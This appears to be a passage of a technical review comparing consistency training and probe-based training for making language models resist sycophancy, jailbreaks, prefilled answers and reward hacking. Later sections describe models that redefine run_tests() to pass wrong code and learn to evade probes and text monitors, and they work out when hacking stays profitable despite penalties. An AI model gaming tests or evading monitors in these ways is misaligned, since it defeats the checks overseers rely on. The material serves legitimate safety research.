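| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 14.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 57.5 | 5.7 | 38.1 |

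The two methods performed about equally on sycophancy. BCT did better on jailbreaks for every model, though ACT came much closer to it on the Gemma 2 models than on the newer ones.

BCT protected Gemini but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Before training, Gemini answered 93.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. These percentages come from only 191 prompts and one chosen version of each method. Some milder BCT runs produced models that refused less but were also less protected.

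Training Gemini with both the BCT and ACT losses gave an attack success rate of 6.6% and an answer rate of 75.7%, almost the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient was much larger than the ACT gradient, because they weighted the ACT loss at only 0.0001.

They had expected either that consistent activations would be too hard to train or that ACT would be far more effective than BCT because it constrains the model's computation more tightly. They write that this expectation was wrong.

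ACT covers only the ending that the two prompts share, which may explain part of the jailbreak gap. In the sycophancy data, the cue can come before the question, so the shared ending can include all the tokens that matter. A jailbreak can surround the request or follow it, which can leave the request outside the shared ending. The model also has to sustain a refusal for a whole response, and BCT trains every token of it, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends on one letter.

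### Attention and feed-forward targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two targets inside the layers. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where each attention head looks. At every position, a head spreads weights that add up to one over the tokens so far. AttCT measures the difference between the clean weights $P$ and the wrapped weights $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages their KL divergences from the midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

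$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean prompt and 0.5 each on the wrapped one, the divergence is 0.10. It cannot exceed 0.69, which keeps training stable.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the vectors inside the feed-forward block (the MLP), taken after the non-linear function. Its loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and wrapped vectors. Both methods train LoRA matrices in the attention blocks and freeze the feed-forward weights, so MLPCT has to work by changing the attention outputs that feed into those weights.

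Averaged over five models, the activation losses removed most of the bias that a suggested answer causes, which Gautam and colleagues measure as how much more likely a model is to choose an answer when the user suggests it. On held-out questions, 19% of the original bias remained after MLPCT, 4% after ACT and 2% after AttCT, compared with 78% after BCT. On one jailbreak test, AttCT reduced average attack success from 35% to 27%, while BCT and MLPCT had no effect. But on the smallest Qwen model, AttCT raised attack success from 6% to 27%.

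BCT's failure conflicts with the earlier results. Gautam and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B had a bias of 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after it, while Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to improve the same model's avoidance of sycophancy by 12 points. A plausible cause is that BCT was trained too little. The published tuning runs for AttCT and MLPCT used a learning rate of 0.000003, whereas BCT worked perfectly in a separate experiment with a peak rate of 0.0002. If the sycophancy runs also used the low rate for BCT, they are weak evidence of how well it can perform.

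The tuning runs contain another warning about such comparisons. With the cosine loss, MLPCT removed 87% of Gemma 3 4B's bias. With squared distance between normalised vectors, it removed only 33%, which Gautam and colleagues attribute to the loss of information about magnitude. But a cosine ignores magnitude too, and for two vectors of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b).$$

The two losses therefore measure the same thing. They probably differed in scale, since averaging a squared distance over thousands of entries makes it thousands of times smaller. Losses with the same target, location and minimum can evidently produce results 54 points apart.

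All four methods also generalised poorly to another kind of sycophancy. On a set of questions in which users reveal their political or philosophical views, the models originally sided with the user 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. After training, they still sided with the user 78% to 84% of the time on average.

### How different the solutions are

BCT and ACT each lowered their own loss in Gemma 3 4B without lowering the other's, which is the best evidence that they fix sycophancy in different ways. The answers also differed in style. When a jailbreak demanded a boastful character who never refuses, Gemini gave a standard refusal after BCT. After ACT, it stayed in character and bragged, but warned about the dangers and withheld the instructions. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT makes responses less varied because it trains the model on specific words.

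For each method, Gautam and colleagues averaged the shift in Gemma 3 4B's activations between the original and trained models over 300 sycophancy prompts. At layer 13, the shifts from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT had average cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with each other. Ordinary instruction tuning produced no such agreement. Copying one ACT activation from layer 26 of the residual stream into the original model corrected 78% of the answers that consistency training had corrected.

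Convergence among the three is not very surprising, because they train attention weights on the same prompts to remove the same influence, and two models with identical residual streams would also have identical feed-forward vectors. Still, it suggests that the choice among internal targets matters less than the choice between internal targets and text.

BCT's shift was unrelated to the other three at layer 13 and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT learns a different correction. However, BCT had failed to reduce this model's bias, so it may have learned no correction at all. The loss curves from Irpan and colleagues are firmer evidence because both methods worked in their experiment.

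### Prefilled answers and long conversations

Matching activations on the prompt can't train a model to resist a prefilled answer. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so if an attacker adds "Sure, here is" after the prompt, the activations on the prompt do not change. Any loss that compares activations on the shared prompt tokens is therefore zero from the start, and so is its gradient.

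For this threat, Gautam and colleagues also changed BCT. They trained the model to reproduce, after every token of the prefill, the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Since the original model usually begins with a refusal, this trains the new model to start refusing at any point in the prefill. They also added a small loss on ordinary refusals. Before training, prefilling raised compliance by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero. With ACT, the increases were 50 and 80 points. A loss of zero should leave a model unchanged, so something else in the training run must have made Gemma worse.

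The problem comes from the positions being compared, and an activation-level loss can be applied at other positions. Circuit breakers, which greatly reduced the success of prefilling, apply their loss to the tokens of harmful answers. This is possible because the loss does not require a clean counterpart for each token.

Long conversations cause a similar difficulty. Gemma models that are repeatedly told their answer is wrong begin to write as if distressed. Gautam and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns, regardless of what it wrote, and had another model rate its frustration from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the rating was 5 or higher on the last turn.

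| | Untrained | Instruction tuning | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from real users (%) | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Trick mathematics puzzles (%) | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |

The clean prompt contained only the original question, whose tokens come before all the rejections, so matching them would again give a loss of zero. Gautam and colleagues extended the comparison to the latest answer and rejection, but those tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Many activations can satisfy such a loss, and the loss does not favour those that produce a calm reply.

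Their second reason is that matching every number in the activations dilutes the few directions that carry frustration. This seems weaker, because it applies equally to sycophancy, where the same losses worked. BCT also had extra help from its targets, which were written answers to the original question. Another model had edited some of them to sound right in the conversation.

The paper's claim that the internal methods made the model worse also needs qualifying. Ordinary instruction tuning raised frustration on real users' requests by 16 points, so some of the increase under the internal methods may come from fine-tuning in general. The untrained model also ended 42% of conversations about real requests, and 47% of those about puzzles, with a command that supposedly deleted the model. These rates fell in five of the six tests of internal methods, though far less than with BCT, which cut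 them to 2% and zero.

### Training on one threat and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues then tested three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on threats they hadn't trained against. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Share of sycophantic bias left | Average frustration, puzzles | Rise in compliance from prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
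| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved the sycophantic bias, but attack success on direct harmful requests was 51% afterwards, compared with 49% before. Since the model didn't get better at refusing, it is unlikely to have transferred that skill to other threats. Some of the benefit may come from any further training on calm, ordinary answers, since instruction tuning alone lowered average frustration on the puzzles from 4.50 to 3.20.

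The most alarming transfer in the paper may be a labelling error. Gautam and colleagues say that training against frustration raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87, and explain that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping. But their appendix reports the same rise in the refusal rate, for what appears to be the same model and test, which would mean the training helped. The appendix version is more believable because it gives the sample size and compares the result with instruction tuning.

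Two other harms don't depend on this figure. Training with MLPCT against sycophancy made the model more frustrated. Training with BCT against frustration made the model easier to draw into a harmful role when facts about a person such as Hitler followed the question. Its alignment score in that test fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100, while models trained with the three internal methods stayed within about three points of the original score. When the same facts came before the question, BCT raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5.

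### A rule for choosing a method

Gautam and colleagues recommend internal losses when a wrapper causes the problem and the prompts share tokens that the loss can compare. They recommend BCT when the problem develops over the course of a response or conversation. The table compares these recommendations with the results.

| Problem | Shared tokens that the added text can affect | Choice by shared tokens | Better in experiments |
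|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | The question | Internal | About equal for Irpan and colleagues, internal for Gautam and colleagues |
| Jailbreak wrappers | Often the request, sometimes only the closing tokens | Internal | BCT for Irpan and colleagues, AttCT for Gautam and colleagues |
| Facts about a persona before the question | The question | Internal | BCT |
| Prefilled answers | None | BCT | BCT |
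| Repeated rejection | None | BCT | BCT |

The third row is from a separate test with 44 personas. With 32 facts about a harmful person in the prompt, the untrained model took on that identity 93% of the time. The rate was zero after BCT or MLPCT, 39% after ACT and 49% after AttCT. MLPCT also lowered the alignment score for harmless personas from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100. Gautam and colleagues class this as a problem that calls for BCT, but the facts are a wrapper followed by a shared question, so one could equally have used their rule to predict the opposite.

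The rule holds in one direction, because a matching loss provides no training signal if the added text can't affect any shared token. When the text can affect shared tokens, ACT is possible but not necessarily the better choice. On jailbreaks, BCT produced larger improvements than ACT in a study that tuned each method separately.

### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Starting from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they fine-tuned 108 models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The other five generate new training answers, for example by sampling several and keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

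Each entry in the table is the average change in the rate of misbehaviour over 20 runs, in percentage points. Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant feature, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience.

| Fault before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
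| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Moving the loss from tokens to activations made little difference to the first two faults and didn't protect against either kind of harm in the last. The methods went in opposite directions only on spurious correlations, where neither result was statistically significant. BCT's increase in sycophancy wasn't significant either, but ACT made 18 of 20 sycophantic models worse.

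These sycophantic models often agreed with users' mistakes even on prompts that were supposed to be clean, so both methods trained them toward bad targets. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models that rarely did so. Instruction tuning seems to protect against this problem too. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned ones.

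Africa and Mani suggest that training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic answers follow a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacks vary widely. Africa and Mani compared answers from a small and a large model to the same prompts, and found that the KL divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because they had only four faults to compare, their explanation is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established rule.

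A model needs a new safety check even after successful training. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### The effect of fresh data

Both BCT and ACT take their targets from the model they are about to train. Supervised fine-tuning often uses stale answers, written by an older model, so BCT or ACT could outperform it because of fresher data rather than a different loss. Irpan and colleagues checked this by training models on stale answers with the same cross-entropy loss as BCT, five to resist sycophancy and three to resist jailbreaks. The table shows the three models they tested on both problems.

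| | Sycophancy avoided: stale answers | BCT | ACT | Attack success: stale answers | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 11.3 | 27.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 38.1 |

On sycophancy, the source of the answers usually mattered more than the location of the loss. In four of the five models, BCT's fresh answers beat stale ones by 6.5 to 10 points, while the gap between BCT and ACT was at most 2.5. Gemma 2 2B did equally well with stale and fresh answers. Training on stale answers also cut Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, whereas BCT left it at 89.1%. On jailbreaks, the location of the loss mattered more than the source of the answers. Both token-level methods beat ACT by at least 25 points, and for the two Gemma models, stale refusals worked better than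 fresh ones. The two tests used different kinds of stale data, since the sycophancy answers came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the refusals came from the previous generation of the same model family.

Training on fresh answers can also change a model without a consistency objective. Africa and Mani trained some of their misbehaving models on the models' own most probable answers, without selecting among them or adding cues. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. The drop in reward hacking is a small part of the 48.5-point reduction from BCT, and fresh answers can't explain the effect of ACT, which doesn't train on generated answers. But the effect of fresh answers alone is close to that of several methods that generate and select answers, which suggests that much of those methods' effect comes from the new text.

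BCT's answers are fresh only at the start, because the initial model writes them all before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, keep the loss on tokens but have the model write a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy, which has the clean prompt, then scores each token $y_t$ of that answer:

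$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{wrapped}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{clean}, y_{<t}).$$

If the model begins its answer with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.01 under the frozen copy, $\delta_t$ is 4.1 and training makes "Sure" less likely. If it instead writes "Sorry", with a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.9 under the copy, $\delta_t$ is −1.1 and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

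Across three models, on-policy training reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. The two did about equally well on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker broke about 12% and 4% of held-out cases for two Qwen models after BCT, and 0% and 1% after on-policy training. (The abstract gives BCT a lower average success rate than these figures imply.)

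The methods differed more in their side effects. After jailbreak training with BCT, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three general benchmarks, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability. BCT had barely affected general ability in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests, so the damage depends on the model and the training recipe.

These results show how much a token-level method can improve without a loss on activations. However, on-policy training simultaneously switches to the model's own current answers and reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises the model for producing unlikely text instead of for failing to cover the examples. It also requires the model to keep generating answers throughout training. The comparison did not include ACT.

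### Matching only the outcome

BCT can teach a model to hide a cue's influence. Its target answer never mentions the cue, because the clean prompt didn't contain one, so training penalises honest remarks such as "you suggested B". In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this on questions where the cue still changed the model's answer. After BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue much less often in those cases. A comparison with control models, trained in the same way but with two copies of the clean prompt, showed that the consistency objective caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning in general.

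Their alternative uses an answer-level loss. For each question, the model writes 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. If $p$ is the share that follow the cue's suggestion on the wrapped prompt and $p_0$ is the share that happen to give the same answer on the clean one, an answer to the wrapped prompt earns

$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if it gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With $p$ = 0.40 and $p_0$ = 0.05, following the suggestion earns −0.21 and any other choice earns +0.14. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model is free to discuss the cue.

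BCT reduced bias more than rate matching on the kind of cue used in training. On five other kinds, rate matching did as well as BCT for Llama and better for gpt-oss-20b, where BCT brought no average improvement. Rate matching largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained kind less often. It used only 64 questions, compared with BCT's 2,048, but needed over 16,000 sampled answers. Imran and colleagues didn't test ACT, but they argue that it should also discourage mentions of the cue, since it trains the model to process the prompt as if the cue weren't there.

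### Activations first, then tokens

Training on activations and text together did not help with Gemini's jailbreaks, and Gautam and colleagues found no consistent benefit from running two internal methods in sequence. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) reports more success with a different target. It uses in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The model's activations then differ from those of a model fine-tuned on the same task.

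IA2 first trains the model to reproduce, without examples in its prompt, the activations it has when the examples are present, and then applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This sequence improved accuracy on 12 benchmarks in two model families. It also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

ACT trains the model only to ignore something in the prompt. IA2's target contains information from examples that the model won't have later, which may be why the activation stage adds something that the text loss doesn't. Similarly, in Yang and Park's transfer between city models, activations carried over an ability that output probabilities had not. The IA2 and city-model studies both concern skills, and neither tested whether the approach also makes safety training hold up better.

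## Using probe readings as rewards and penalties

Consistency training and IA2 both need a second prompt that produces good activations to copy, whereas a probe needs only labelled examples of a behaviour. The probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, which training can raise or lower. This leaves the other directions in the activations unconstrained, and how much that matters depends on how training uses the number.

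### Three ways to use a probe's score

Suppose a probe estimates toxicity as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation and $w$ the probe's direction. A differentiable penalty adds this estimate to an ordinary text loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to $h$ is $\lambda p(1-p)\,w$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reading of 0.9, that is 0.09$w$, so training moves the activation directly against the probe's direction. The model can lower the penalty by representing the same toxic sentence differently, so the text doesn't have to change.

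A score-only reward treats the reading as a plain number for ranking or rewarding answers. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the probe scores them 0.2 and 0.9 for toxicity. If $s$ is the logit of the milder answer minus that of the more toxic one, the expected score is $0.2\,\sigma(s) + 0.9\,(1-\sigma(s))$. The policy gradient lowers it by pushing $s$ upwards with strength

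$$\sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))\,(0.9-0.2) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.175.$$

The probe's direction $w$ doesn't appear in this formula, because no gradient passes through the probe. In GRPO, lowering every reading in a group equally would leave the advantages unchanged.

The readings may still come from the policy's own activations, so an update can change later scores as a side effect. A frozen-copy reward prevents this by running the policy's text through a fixed earlier copy of the model and taking the readings from that copy.

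| | Differentiable penalty | Score-only reward | Frozen-copy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations the probe reads | The trained model's | The trained model's | A fixed copy's |
| Gradient path | Through the probe into the activations | From the log-probabilities of the answer | From the log-probabilities of the answer |
| How the score can fall while the behaviour stays | The model represents the same text differently | The model writes text that the probe misjudges, or its activations drift | The model writes text that the probe misjudges |

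### Probes against toxicity

In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by penalising a linear probe's predictions. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two ways of using probes on a version of Gemma 3 1B without alignment training. Each probe was trained on 500 examples and took as input the average layer-20 activation over an answer's tokens.

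For the score-only version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments before DPO training. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO then trained the model on these pairs. A comparison run used a text classifier to choose the pairs.

For the differentiable penalty, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's estimate to the loss. They wanted to know whether a model could learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. After each run, they also tested probes not used in training and probes retrained on the model's new activations.

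| Training | Share of toxic answers | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The share of toxic answers was 0.23 before DPO, so ranking by probe clearly helped. Ranking by the text classifier did slightly better, but the same classifier also scored the final answers, which favours that run.

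The penalty did very little. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three answers in a single training run. Across penalty weights from 1 to 1,000, the toxic share ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a penalty, and heavier penalties didn't reliably lower it. The design may explain this. The dataset fixes the text that the probe reads, so the model can't lower the penalty by writing something milder. It can only represent the toxic comments differently, while the text loss still trains it to write them.

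Surprisingly, the table shows that toxicity became harder to detect after DPO with the text classifier than after DPO with a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features the probe reads in order to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. But the DPO loss contains only the two texts, whichever tool ranked them, and the probe never runs during training. Small samples could also explain the difference, since a model that is toxic 11% of the time produces few toxic answers to test a probe on. The retrained probes also did worse than the old ones, which is odd because retraining fits a probe to the new activations. With one seed and noisy measurements, the experiment shows that ranking answers with a probe needn't ruin the probe, but it is weak evidence that probes are safer than classifiers.

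Using ten probes added little in either kind of training, although the average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.25. Retraining one probe afterwards recovered most of the accuracy lost to the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all the readings but left toxic text ranked above harmless text, so a lower threshold would restore much of the detection.

### Rewards for correcting false claims

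Toxicity is easy to judge from text, so a probe has little to add there. Factual accuracy is harder, because checking a long answer about history or medicine takes web searches for dozens of claims. Prasad and colleagues did this checking with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of sample answers, then trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to predict Gemini's verdicts. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses a frozen-copy reward and works as follows:

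1. The policy writes a long factual answer.
2. One probe marks the passages that make checkable claims, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false.
3. When that chance is high, the software asks the policy, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A frozen copy of the original model reads the policy's response. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections.
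5. The software multiplies this score by the original model's marks for legibility and relevance, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in compute. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Gemma's activations also held information that the model couldn't express in text. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 responses gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade the same responses in text.

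The complete RLFR system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained policy writing fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the last 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and in-answer corrections but no RLFR training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims. Most of the improvement therefore came from monitoring the model as it wrote, though training added substantially to it.

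In the final test, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the model's false claims. The model corrected 22% of those the probes caught and properly retracted another 36%, so even the complete system dealt with only about a third of all false claims.

The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmark scores changed by at most one point. Responses selected with the reward probes were equally good whether the probes ran on the trained policy's activations or the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues checked this on one seed.

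Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the error and the test would miss it. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand to guard against this. They work at Goodfire, which offers a platform for designing and monitoring models with interpretability tools, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. A replication by another group would be valuable.

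### Penalties for tampering with tests

RLFR tries to strengthen a good behaviour, whereas *Steering RL Training* (2025) uses probes to suppress a bad one that the model would otherwise learn during reinforcement learning. In its experiment, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and a function named in the prompt, run_tests(), checks each solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one and can approve a wrong solution.

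The untrained model did this in 0.09% of answers. It learned the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO training, and by the end it was hacking in 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. The evaluation used other function names, so the model was not just writing one memorised name.

The researchers trained a probe to recognise hacked solutions and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged one, without passing a gradient through the probe. They compared the probe with a monitor with access to the true test results, a version of that monitor with a tenth of its labels flipped, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the text. They also tried screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update instead of penalising them. They did three training runs for each combination.

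| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True test results | 100% | Almost no hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| True results with flipped labels | 90% | 15% hacking on average, all from one run's failure | – |
| Probe | 80% | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Text judge | About 50% | Protected against hacking, but the model learned less coding | Two runs learned to hack |

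The probe with a penalty did better than the 90%-accurate monitor. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking. A simpler possibility is that accuracy is the wrong measure, because it mixes missed hacks with false alarms. The text judge was right only about half the time, yet caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Its false alarms mainly harmed the model's progress at coding.

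Missing even a small share of hacks can leave hacking worthwhile. Any properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned 3 more, and the penalty was 3 points. If a monitor catches a share $q$ of hacks and the penalty is $P$, the average hack earns $3.5 - qP$. With $q = 0.9$ and $P = 3$, that is 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest but wrong solution. Most honest solutions to hard problems are wrong, so the model still gains by hacking, as it did in the failed run. For the average hack to earn less than an honest but wrong solution, the penalty must exceed $3/q$, or 3.33 points here. With a penalty of 4, the average hack would earn −0.1.

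GRPO magnifies the effect of the few hacks that go undetected. In a group of 16 answers, suppose one undetected hack earns 3.5 points and the other 15 answers earn 0.5 each. The hack's advantage is then +3.9, and every other answer's is −0.26. A caught hack among those 15 gets the same advantage as an honest failure, because the penalty only cancels the reward gained by hacking. A larger penalty would actively discourage hacking, but it would also punish honest answers more severely when they are wrongly flagged.

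Screening was less reliable for a related reason. In one run with the probe, the software eventually discarded over half the answers, so the few hacks the probe missed dominated the rest. Hacking rose slowly even with perfect screening, which removed the hacked answers but kept correct answers that also replaced the tests. Training on those answers reinforced the test replacement.

With only three runs for each combination, the contrast between 0% and 15% depends on one failure. In the runs that learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. The text judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one of its failed runs the answers became much longer. Models can learn to lower a probe's score while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

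*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) follows this up with Qwen3-4B in three environments: the test-overwriting coding task, medical chats where the model can earn reward by flattering users, and biographies where it can earn reward by inventing facts. On the coding task, models sometimes evaded highly accurate probes and text judges because these monitors had systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the model more information suppressed hacking better, but the model also evaded them more often, because it can learn from a detailed score both what to avoid and what escapes notice. Better-designed monitors cut hacking in the medical and biography environments from 70–100% to zero.

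### Adjusting rewards by a concept score

The probe for test overwriting was trained on hacked solutions from models that had already learned to hack. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did not need such solutions to find a "shortcut" direction. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts in ordinary life. One sentence might describe closing customer complaints without fixing anything, while its partner describes fixing the underlying problem. They used 60 of the pairs to compute the direction, as the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of sentence. It ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly and separated hacked from honest code with an AUC of 0.97.

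During GRPO, each answer gets a score $s_i$ along this direction. Wu and Tang subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation to get $z_i$. If $z_i$ is positive, the reward $r_i$ becomes

$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big).$$

Otherwise the reward stays the same, so an answer gains nothing extra from an unusually low score. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. Wu and Tang also tried subtracting $\alpha z_i$ instead of multiplying. They tried both versions on small models that could rewrite the tests. The table gives percentages, and coding ability was measured without access to the tests.

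| Intervention during training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Coding | Llama 3.2 3B: hacking | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Remove the direction while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Subtract from the reward | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Text judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiply the reward | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

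Wu and Tang used $\alpha = 2$, and the value matters a lot. A successful hack again earns 3.5 points. With $z_i = 1$, the formula reduces this to 0.94 points at $\alpha = 1$, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. At $\alpha = 2$, it reduces the reward to −1.62. Consistent with this, hacking in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$ and then levelled off. Subtraction with $\alpha = 2$ leaves the same hack with 1.5 points, which may be why it worked less well.

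At $\alpha = 2$, the change that Wu and Tang describe as a discount turns every positive reward with an above-average score negative, because $\sigma(z_i)$ is above 0.5 whenever $z_i$ is positive. This should also penalize honest, correct solutions that score slightly above average. In practice the harm was small. On a version of the task without the loophole, Phi-4-mini scored 15.0% with the method and 15.2% without it.

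The advantage over reading the text was a modest 7 to 9 percentage points, and the judge's prompt was deliberately general. Wu and Tang left trained probes out of the comparison because they require labelled hacks. Their method also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B, so the effect isn't limited to the two main models.

Ensuring that honest solutions earn enough reward can also reduce hacking. Phi-4-mini first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then turned to honest solutions, but went back to hacking when these earned too little reward. Given easier problems, it kept solving them honestly. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to hacking. In the follow-up, Qwen3-4B also hacked less when training included easier problems.

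### When the score rises and the behaviour doesn't

A very accurate probe can still be a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

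They then used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two stayed close together for the first 30 steps, so a short test would have missed the problem. When they started from a model without earlier reinforcement learning, the score passed 0.9 within 30 steps and the share of correct answers fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

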